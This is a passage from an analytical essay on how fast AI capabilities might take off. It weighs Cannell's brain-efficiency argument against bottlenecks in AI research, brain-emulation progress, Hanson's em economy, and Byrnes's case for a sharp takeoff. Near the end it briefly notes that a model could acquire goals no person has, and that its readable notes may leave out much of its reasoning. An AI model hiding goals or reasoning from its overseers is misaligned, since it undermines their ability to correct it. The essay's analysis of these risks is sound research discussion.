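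AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half, however much that process improves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, in keeping with the common remark that such agents only get the low-hanging fruit. Progress of this kind speeds up for a while and then returns to the human pace.

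Although none of these bottlenecks is certain to hold, they are better arguments for a slow takeoff than the brain's efficiency is, because each concerns something that a software takeoff needs.

### What AI adds to AI research so far

The companies report rapid change in how their own researchers work. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer adds in a day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared model and human decisions about the next step in a research project, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on coding agents by the company's median researcher rises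 from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure activity or spending, which can grow much faster than results. Six hundred dollars buys four hours of an engineer's time at the $150 an hour METR assumes, so even if the agents' work were worth what it cost, they would add the equivalent of about half an engineer. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the NanoGPT record of March 2026, the models made only small contributions. People had already improved the starting version 78 times, so the easy gains were gone, but the same will be true of anything a frontier laboratory asks an AI to improve. In September 2026, after the growth in code and spending, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

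Forecasters in a METR study thought in August 2025 that a large speed-up was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave an 8 percent chance.

If software improves by a factor of 3 a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 4.2 years and a millionfold improvement takes 12.6 years. One of the commenters who debated Cannell expected AI to achieve roughly the hundredfold improvement in 6 to 12 months, before it needed better hardware. Research would have to go four to eight times as fast as it does now. No one has demonstrated that large a speedup, but it is not absurd for a company whose AI could do all the work of its staff. To achieve the millionfold improvement in a week, the company would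 have to do research, including experiments, about 650 times as fast as now on the chips it already had.

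## What brain emulation needs and how fast change would follow it

Building a whole brain emulation doesn't require inventing a better learning algorithm, because its engineers would copy the one in a particular brain. An emulation is also the most literal version of the brain-like AGI that Cannell expects, so it ought to be the best case for his claim that AI will pass the human level slowly.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They define a simulation as anything that produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.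 An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

### From a brain to a program

Emulating a brain ideally starts while the animal is alive, because researchers need recordings of its neurons' activity to adjust and test the model. They then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, but the preserved tissue lasts, so the scan can take as long as necessary.

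Scanning a human brain within ten years at present speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the later steps. This would reduce them to around 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could store. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. It also preserves labels that mark particular proteins.

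The next step is tracing, in which software follows each neuron from slice to slice and people correct the places where it has cut one neuron in two or joined two together. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on fish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing the job for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Mammal neurons are also harder to trace than fish neurons. Correcting the local branches of a single large cell in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. Google's PATHFINDER software reportedly makes correction 84 times faster, though so far only on high-quality images of one kind.

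A wiring map leaves out most of what a neuron does with its inputs. Electron microscopes reveal little about a cell's transmitters, receptors and ion channels, which determine whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, and how strongly. Researchers can infer some of this from shape, since larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. They could measure the rest by recording every neuron, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In a mouse, microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Anyone building a human emulation will therefore have to work out what each cell does from its structure, using rules learned in smaller animals.

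Finally, the engineers run the model, connect it to a real or virtual body, and compare it with the original. Quite different model settings can produce the same activity, so matching the recorded activity isn't enough. A better test is to silence the same neurons in the model and the animal and see whether both change in the same way.

### How much detail is enough

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's biology it has to include. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the requirement at several levels of detail. AI Impacts (2015) lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. The last column gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on that for ordinary computers.

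| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of the cell | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Metabolome | the concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |

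The first projection can now be checked. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, so $1 million bought 33 of them, with a combined 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2032, roughly halfway between the two dates.

Zanichelli and colleagues have more recent figures for individual neurons. The simplest spiking model treats a neuron as a single voltage that leaks away and sets off a spike when it crosses a threshold, and takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model with explicit sodium and potassium channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For simulating a mouse brain, they allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Applied to 86 billion neurons, that comes to

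0.3 to 4 million × 86 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

which is somewhat below the roadmap's lowest figure. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is lower still, but he was asking what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and an emulation has to reproduce its workings too.

Nobody knows which level is sufficient. The three levels span seven orders of magnitude, more than the whole range of improvement that Cannell and Yudkowsky debated.

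Even the spiking emulation, which needs the least compute of the three, is a problem for Cannell's argument. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it would occupy about 1,000 H100s and draw around 1.3 megawatts, so a literal copy of a brain could still leave five orders of magnitude of room to improve energy use.

### How far the wiring maps have got

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Known cost or labour |
|---|---|---|---|
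| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | the whole animal, about ten times | about $16,500 per neuron for the first map |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned and traced by software; people are still correcting it | about $100 per neuron |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 in the whole central nervous system | one female brain and one male central nervous system | 33 person-years of proofreading for the female brain |
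| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain | $33 million planned for a project covering ten cubic millimetres |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | over 3.5 hours of correction per neuron |

The worm C. elegans is a reason not to expect too much from a wiring map. Its wiring has been public since 1986, and models that combine the wiring with a simulated body now reproduce some of its behaviours. But forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated the animal, which has only 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that even a model trained purely on recordings of the worm would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

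Work on flies has gone better. The FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. A later map of a male includes the ventral nerve cord, roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google researchers Januszewski and Jain presented that map in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that it has more than 300 million connections. That is about six times the female count for a nervous system only slightly larger, so the two projects are presumably counting differently.

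Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They gave each of more than 127,000 neurons the simplest spiking rule and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. They then adjusted one number, which scaled the strength of all synapses together, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Of 164 experimental predictions, 91 percent were correct (Futurism gives 95 percent), including some about the effects of silencing particular neurons. Adjusting only one number left little room to fit the answers in advance, so the wiring must contain a lot of information about how these circuits work.

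But the tests were mostly about feeding and grooming, which researchers already understood well. Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, whereas real ones fire spontaneously. The model also leaves out the direct electrical junctions between neurons, treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation, and does not learn.

### The fly that was not uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claims to have connected a complete brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body.

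The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the project as an integration of models that other groups had already published. The brain model is by Shiu, who is on the Eon team. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a small set of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. Two of the types in the set steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, then move the legs. The engineers set by hand how strongly the command neurons affect the movement. The model includes the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

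So the brain model controls when the fly turns and eats, but something else produces the walking movements. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critic asked how the model could control a body without a modelled spinal cord, and where the data were. The missing nerve cord has about 33,000 neurons, a fifth of the fly's central nervous system. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's whole range of behaviour. The demonstration is a useful test bed, but much of it is simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction.

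### Fish, mice and people

The larval zebrafish is transparent, so researchers have far better data on its activity than on its wiring. The ZAPBench dataset contains recordings of over 70,000 neurons in one fish, taken roughly once a second for about two hours. That rate is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Models trained on the dataset predict the next moment quite well, but their predictions get worse further ahead. The models don't include a body, and most don't use wiring data. The wiring of the same fish is due for release soon, which would give researchers both structure and activity from one vertebrate brain.

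The MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the living animal. Software did most of the tracing, and people have fully corrected only about 2 percent of the cells. The best predictions of mouse neural activity come from a neural network that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons. It predicted how mouse neurons would respond to new films. The network did not use the wiring, so we learn much less from it about what causes the cortex's responses than about the responses themselves.

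Supercomputers can now run brain models much larger than anyone knows how to fill in with the details of a particular brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections between regions, so it represents a typical mouse cortex and not the memories or habits of any individual mouse.

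A group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. After fitting, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real brain scans across the cortex. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain. At the same efficiency, running it at normal speed would take around a million of those GPUs, so the theoretical FLOP/s figures probably make emulation look easier than it is with today's engineering.

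The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports another such project, a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It adds that the project's feasibility and usefulness are still in question. Such a model could be valuable in medicine without being an upload of a particular person.

### Which obstacle falls last

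Emulating a human brain requires a scan of it, an understanding of what each kind of cell does, and a large enough computer. How quickly the world changes after the first emulation depends heavily on which of these arrives last.

If recent growth continues, the world will have roughly 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they could do 5.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. We also assume that renting one costs $20,000 a year, about what Cannell allowed when he argued with Kokotajlo.

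| Assumed need per emulation | Emulations at human speed on all the chips | Rent for one, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 180,000 | $6 million |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 53,000 | $20 million |
| 10²² FLOP/s | 5 | $200 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP/s | one, running 190 times too slowly | – |

If an emulation needs 10²² FLOP/s and everything else is ready, computing power is the last obstacle. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could run one person at half speed, at a cost of $100 billion a year. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world's chips could run 17 emulations after one year, 58 after two, and a million after about ten. Everybody would expect this growth, and the first emulations would be too slow and expensive to do much damage or good. This is close to the gradual takeoff that Cannell describes.

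Suppose that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is enough, but that scanning or neuroscience delays emulation until 2044. If chips get 49 percent better per dollar each year, the same computing will be about a thousand times cheaper by then. Running an emulation would cost $20,000 a year, and the world could run about 50 million of them even if spending on chips had not grown. The first working emulation could become a workforce as large as a big country's as soon as the owners of the chips chose to load it. They could also run some copies faster than a person thinks, within the limits of memory and wiring. This is the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described for AI software.

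Memory requirements make the change somewhat less abrupt in both cases. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human emulation takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Each H100-equivalent has around 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one emulation would take 13,000 to 26,000 chips, and the chips of 2026 would have room for 2,000 to 4,000 emulations instead of 53,000. Copies of the same person could share their synapse data at first, but each would need more memory of its own as the copies learned different things and their synapses changed.

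How surprising the first human emulations would be also depends on whether scanning or neuroscience is ready last. If scanning is last, the first emulations would be copies of very few people, because each new person needs another very expensive scan. Researchers would probably have had years of experience with emulated mice by then. If neuroscience is last, laboratories may already have stored scans of many people that nobody can run. One discovery about how synapses behave could then make it possible to run them all at about the same time, on hardware that is already switched on. This is the most abrupt case, and outsiders would have little warning, because a model that is nearly right may not do anything impressive.

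Of the three, computing now looks least likely to be last, at least if a spiking model is good enough. Engineers have already run crude simulations of networks roughly the size of a human brain. Scanning is far behind but improving quickly. An Asimov Press essay cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and could take 17 years. (Zanichelli and colleagues put the proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion".) The essay estimates that about $100 million and five years would now be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER. Nobody has yet combined these methods on anything close to a whole mouse brain. At the estimated rate of $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost about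 $120 billion, less than the AI industry spends on chips and data centres in a year.

Money and microscopes would help much less with the neuroscience. Researchers don't yet know which details they can leave out, and for the worm that question has stayed open for a long time even though its wiring map is complete. So neuroscience seems most likely to be the last obstacle, which would make a slow start less likely. The main reason to doubt this is that the obstacles are linked. If neuroscientists find that an emulation must track ion channels or chemistry, the computing it needs rises by four to seven orders of magnitude, and computing becomes the last obstacle instead.

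The essay's author expects a human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades but not in the next few years, so another kind of AGI could easily come first.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson worked out what might happen once people can be emulated as "ems". Raising and training a skilled worker takes about twenty years, so an economy that doubled its machines every year would soon run short of people to use them. An em takes only as long to produce as a computer. Once the first ems work, employers can copy the best engineer or lawyer as often as they like, and competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. Labour then grows as fast as factories run by ems can build computers.

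For the rate of growth, Hanson looks at history. He divides the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate. The economy (or, for the earliest era, the population) doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years since industry took over. The two changes of era therefore sped up growth by factors of

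250,000 / 900 ≈ 280

900 / 15 = 60

If a third change were of similar size, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson guesses that the em economy would double about every month. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year.

He also expects typical ems to run around a thousand times faster than people. Each doubling would then feel like about 83 years to them, so their economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us. Although he argued for gradual change against Yudkowsky, the change he forecasts would, in calendar time, be one of the fastest anybody has proposed. He expects many firms and cities of ems to grow together, with no single machine taking over.

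The estimate rests on only two data points, one of which depends on guesses about the size of the Stone Age population. It also assumes that every essential input can grow as fast as the economy. The world's AI computing has recently doubled about every seven months by taking a growing share of spending from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do. For a whole economy to double in a month, its chip factories and power stations would have to double in a month too. A fast em could finish the drawings for a power station in an afternoon, but the concrete would still take as long to set as it does now.

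But even if Hanson's estimate is ten times too fast, the economy would double in ten months, which is faster than the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition of takeoff. Whether a four-year doubling came first would depend on how expensive the early emulations were. There would probably be time for a four-year doubling if computing power were the last obstacle. If the last obstacle were neuroscience, the world could have only months to adjust, even if AGI were as much like an upload as Cannell thinks.

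## Whether AI is being built by imitating the brain

Very few AI developers are trying to copy a particular brain, and most of Cannell's argument doesn't require them to. He treats emulation as the extreme case of a broader prediction that AGI will be a network that learns much as a brain does, from similar data. He gave his reasons for this prediction in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), years before his posts on efficiency.

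His claims depend on different kinds of likeness, and a machine can have one without the others:

| Claim | What has to resemble a brain |
|---|---|
| Hardware has little room to improve after AGI | the number and kind of operations the machine performs |
| Training an AGI takes about as much computation as a human lifetime | the learning algorithm |
| Ability won't jump when AGI arrives | the source of ability, which must be scale and not a special mechanism |
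| An AGI needs only about as much alignment as people do | what the machine knows and wants |

### One general learner or many special tools

Cannell's view of AGI comes from one side of an old dispute about the human mind. The other side is evolved modularity, a theory popularised by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. It holds that the mind is a collection of programs that each evolved to solve one problem, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. If they are right, much of what people can do is innate, and learning mostly adjusts existing programs.

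Cannell calls the rival theory the universal learning hypothesis. Under this theory, genes supply a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a small stock of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. Before it has any experience, a universal learning machine has only a starting bias towards some programs, a function that scores outcomes, and a procedure for rewriting its own program to score better. Cannell thinks an adult mind is 99.999 percent culture, measured by information, though he doesn't explain how he got that number.

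His argument from the size of the genome is better. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so there is only one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. Genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but in a large brain they can only encode a repeated pattern. This rules out a mind whose every connection is innate, but not evolved modules, because a useful circuit might take very few bits to describe.

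The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by listening to the echoes of their own clicks, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mostly in areas that normally handle vision. Cannell considers this evidence decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex.

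A commenter under the post was not convinced, pointing out that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and that many mammals can do complicated things at birth. The commenter suggested that general learning might be an inefficient fallback that the brain uses when its specialised parts fail. Cannell replied that damaging hardware also damages the software it has learned. He added that small, short-lived animals rely more on innate circuits because they have less time to learn. Rabbits, for example, depend much less on the cortex for movement than large primates do, with cats and dogs in between.

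I think the ferret experiments make it hard to believe that genes wire each area of the cortex for its own job. But they aren't evidence of how good the cortex's learning algorithm is, so we can't use them to determine how much a designer could improve it.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes accepts universal learning for the cortex and several regions connected to it, but evolved modularity for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks generate hunger, fear and other drives. For example, the brainstem seems to have an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes estimates that a full description of human drives would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell thought the estimate reasonable.

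Byrnes and Cannell disagree about which drives are innate. Byrnes believes people are born with a drive for status. Cannell thinks infants acquire it, because they learn early that their parents' beliefs have a large effect on what happens to them. If Byrnes is right, an AI built by copying only the cortex would have a human ability to learn but not human motives, whereas if Cannell is right, a human-like upbringing would give it many of those motives.

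### Why people differ from other primates

If the mind is a set of evolved programs, the natural explanation for human success is that people evolved a new program. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky the view that evolution gave people a core of general intelligence that other primates lacked, but that this core is only a crude first version, so AI designers could improve on it enormously.

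Cannell himself attributes human intelligence to a scaled-up primate brain plus culture. By his estimate, the human brain gets about ten times as much training computation, because it is three times larger and takes three times longer to mature, with small adjustments making up the difference. That was enough for language to emerge, and he attributes the remaining gains to culture. He says a human raised by animals would be only a smart animal.

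AI has already taken this step, since its developers train it on human writing. Cannell argues that there is no second step of the same kind, because a mind with language can already carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and no ability is more general than that.

Some of the evidence fits his account. Ruthenis points out that people went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size, which looks more like culture building up slowly than a new mental program switching on. Some birds solve problems about as well as primates, and octopuses are also quite intelligent. Their brains evolved separately and have different layouts, so they are better evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve than Cannell's comparison of people with whales and elephants.

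Other evidence suggests that learning ability doesn't depend only on scale. A commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* told Cannell about an experiment by Han and colleagues (2013), who put human glial cells (cells that support neurons) into the brains of newborn mice. The mice learned several tasks faster, although their brains were no larger. Cannell admitted that he wouldn't have predicted this. He suggested that the human cells might use more energy, in which case the mice had traded low energy use for faster learning.

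A bigger problem with the claim that the leap can happen only once is that universality is about what a mind can eventually compute, not how quickly minds can share what they know. A teacher needs years to pass on a skill, and every pupil starts as a beginner. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that developers could clone a trained AI and merge what separate clones had learned. Cloning an expert AI would take about as long as copying a file. Even if AI can't repeat the invention of language, it could spread knowledge so much faster than people do that the effect on the world would be comparable.

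### Language models as copies of people

Cannell also expects AI to be human-like because he thinks training on human text distils human minds. This argument doesn't depend on how brains are built. Engineers distil a network by training a second network to reproduce examples of the first one's outputs from the same inputs, without seeing inside the first.

Cannell says this view correctly predicted that language models would share human quirks. The models can write poems and code but struggle to multiply large numbers, and they are susceptible to flattery and to priming (hints that steer a later answer). The resemblance is real, but we should expect it from any system that predicts human writing well, however it works internally. A model and a person may also be bad at multiplication for different reasons.

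Comparisons with brain activity have a similar weakness. Cannell notes in his 2015 post that many different learning algorithms develop the same features as the cortex when they train on suitable images or sounds. He takes this as support for universal learning, since the data seem to determine the result. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we can't use them to determine whether an artificial network learns as the brain does. For example, the mouse model of Wang and colleagues (2025) predicts the activity of visual cortex very well without using the cortex's wiring.

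Artificial networks resemble the brain less in how they learn than in what they learn. Developers train them by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. The commenter who defended evolved modularity said there was no clear evidence that brains do anything similar. Cannell agreed that standard backpropagation isn't biologically plausible, but he expected the brain to use a related method. By 2023 he thought the brain's method was better than the one engineers use.

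The copying argument also depends on how much of a model's ability still comes from human text. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The more the model learns this way, the less reason we have to expect it to think like a person.

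Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that imitation still accounts for most of what models can do. An hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning gives a model orders of magnitude less information than an hour spent on imitation. In the discussion there, Ekdeep Singh, who has researched the question, summarises the literature as showing that later training changes little in a model and that its predictions on the kind of text it was first trained on hardly change.

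Byrnes also points out that people can still mostly read the notes that models write while working on a problem. He compares this with a teenager who becomes a research mathematician. Her younger self couldn't understand the notes she would write as an adult, so the models have apparently changed much less than she did. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned without imitation, surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours.

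A paper from NVIDIA by Liu and colleagues claims that reinforcement learning can discover solutions that were entirely absent from the original model. Byrnes doubts it, and gives an example. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. Reinforcement learning then raises that chance to 95 percent. The chance of solving the whole problem goes from

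0.10²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A model that would never have succeeded now succeeds more than a third of the time, although it could already take every step.

Critics replied that some information matters far more than the rest. One wrote that he could fit a learning algorithm into 500 lines of code. By the same reasoning, a model's goals and methods of reasoning could take up very little information but matter much more than all the facts it knows. Others noted that companies use a substantial share of their training compute (at a guess, 20 percent) for reinforcement learning, and probably wouldn't if it added little. A model's readable notes may also leave out much of its reasoning.

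I think the critics are right about safety. A model could keep a human vocabulary and most human habits while acquiring a few goals that no person has. Cannell's "humans in produces humans out" is therefore a good guide to a model's knowledge but a much worse one to its goals.

Imitation may also fail to teach some things people do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never invent a grammatical language. People also keep learning all their lives, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it. Byrnes thinks a model can't learn to do this by imitation. A commenter under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* answered that researchers are making quick progress on continual learning, and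 cited a February 2026 method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into an update to a model's weights.

### Ruthenis's missing architecture

Ruthenis expects AI to jump in ability when developers find an architecture that language models lack. He agrees that the brain learns most of its algorithms, so he isn't defending evolved modularity. But he argues that whether a learner acquires narrow tricks or a general way of thinking depends on its architecture and training data as well as its size. A child who learns to carry digits can add any two numbers, not just the sums they have memorised. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence has a threshold of this kind.

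Scale alone isn't enough. Ruthenis gives the example of a system that discards its input, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to generate random numbers and outputs one of them. Cannell doesn't dispute that some architectures are useless, but he thinks the right kind is simple, that researchers have known most of it for decades, and that today's models have only a few specific weaknesses. They are poor at planning, for example, and they lack the loops by which a brain feeds its own activity back into itself. He expects fixing these weaknesses to make AI more efficient by some factor without causing a jump.

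Cannell's theory of culture could even make the jump larger. Early humans had to invent farming, writing and science, which took centuries, but an AI that crossed Ruthenis's threshold would already have learned about them from its training data.

Developers have since tested part of this prediction. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter said that attempts to turn language models into agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had basically all failed. He agreed with Ruthenis that there would be a jump when someone got them to work. Agents now write a good deal of code inside AI companies, and Epoch AI's index of abilities has risen steadily over the same period. If models had unused abilities that better planning and memory would release, developers seem to be releasing them a little at a time. Ruthenis can reply that nobody has found the important piece yet. Only an AGI built without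 such a piece would prove him wrong, so the steady progress is a reason to doubt the jump but not to dismiss it.

### Why Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that AGI will work by the brain's learning principles, but he expects a takeoff that Cannell considers very unlikely. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and grows from a fairly small genome. The same cortex that served people on the savannah later let them invent computers and rockets, without any redesign. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes doesn't think any language model will ever be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but he expects a brain-like AI to do so.

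He guesses that such an AI would need a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, which he puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That leaves 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects developers to use something like ten H100s for a training run, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each these would take

2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

Cannell's lowest estimate of the brain's computation over a human lifetime is 10²³ FLOP, which the same ten chips could do in under four months. Anyone who agrees with Cannell about how little the brain computes, and thinks a machine could learn as the brain does, has to take the possibility of such a small AGI seriously.

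Byrnes also expects very little work between the first impressive version and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, while the forecast *AI 2027* allows millions. He thinks language models became useful early because they could copy human knowledge, but will struggle to go beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the start, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything language models can't, it would have solved nearly every problem on the way to superintelligence. Researchers stuck on a detail could look for the answer in the papers on the brain, which Byrnes estimates number 100,000.

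Byrnes therefore expects this kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all, if a single training run produces the whole change. The AI wouldn't have to improve itself. He doesn't expect developers to release weaker versions first, because a better one would arrive before they had finished testing them. He thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

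A commenter on the post argued that takeoff would be slower because researchers would first build a weaker and less efficient version of the new kind of AI. They would combine it with language models, give it human examples to imitate and run it on huge clusters of chips. Somebody would use one of those clusters to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter also pointed out that AI took many years to advance through the range of human skill at chess and Go.

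Both sides can claim Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, so it needed less than three times as much computing. The commenter thinks this overstates the general pace. He expects AI at the level of top humans to gain about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. To go from a skilled person (2 standard deviations above average) to strongly superhuman (7.5 above) would then take

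10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much compute

Whether that slows anything down depends on how much compute the first system needs. If it needed only 2 × 10²² FLOP, the superhuman one would need about 8 × 10²⁶, which the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform in five days at full speed. If the first system needed a thousand times more, so would the superhuman one, and the same chips would take 14 years. We can't infer which is more likely from the brain's own efficiency, because the compute needed depends on how wasteful the first working copy of the brain's methods is.

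I think Byrnes is too confident that nobody will get useful work out of a half-finished version. Developers are very good at finding uses for unfinished AI, and they would have good reason to combine it with the language models they already sell. But even if Byrnes is wrong about some things, his argument is a problem for Cannell. Byrnes's AGI would stay within all of Cannell's energy limits and still change the world in under two years, because existing chips could run it in enormous numbers. Cannell himself wrote in 2015 that AGI of this kind "may appear suddenly".

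So a takeoff needn't be slow just because AI is brain-like. Cannell concludes that it will be slow by adding that today's networks already contain most of what makes the brain work, which makes a jump less likely, and that further ability requires more computing, which makes progress expensive. Both claims fit the history of language models well so far. But language models are expensive to improve largely because they learn much less efficiently than people do. If researchers made AI more like a brain in that respect, they would remove one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff.

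## Whether a slow takeoff gives many chances to correct mistakes

Suppose takeoff lasts for years, whether or not the brain's efficiency is the reason. Cannell concludes that developers can then make mistakes and correct them, instead of getting only the one critical try that a foom would allow.

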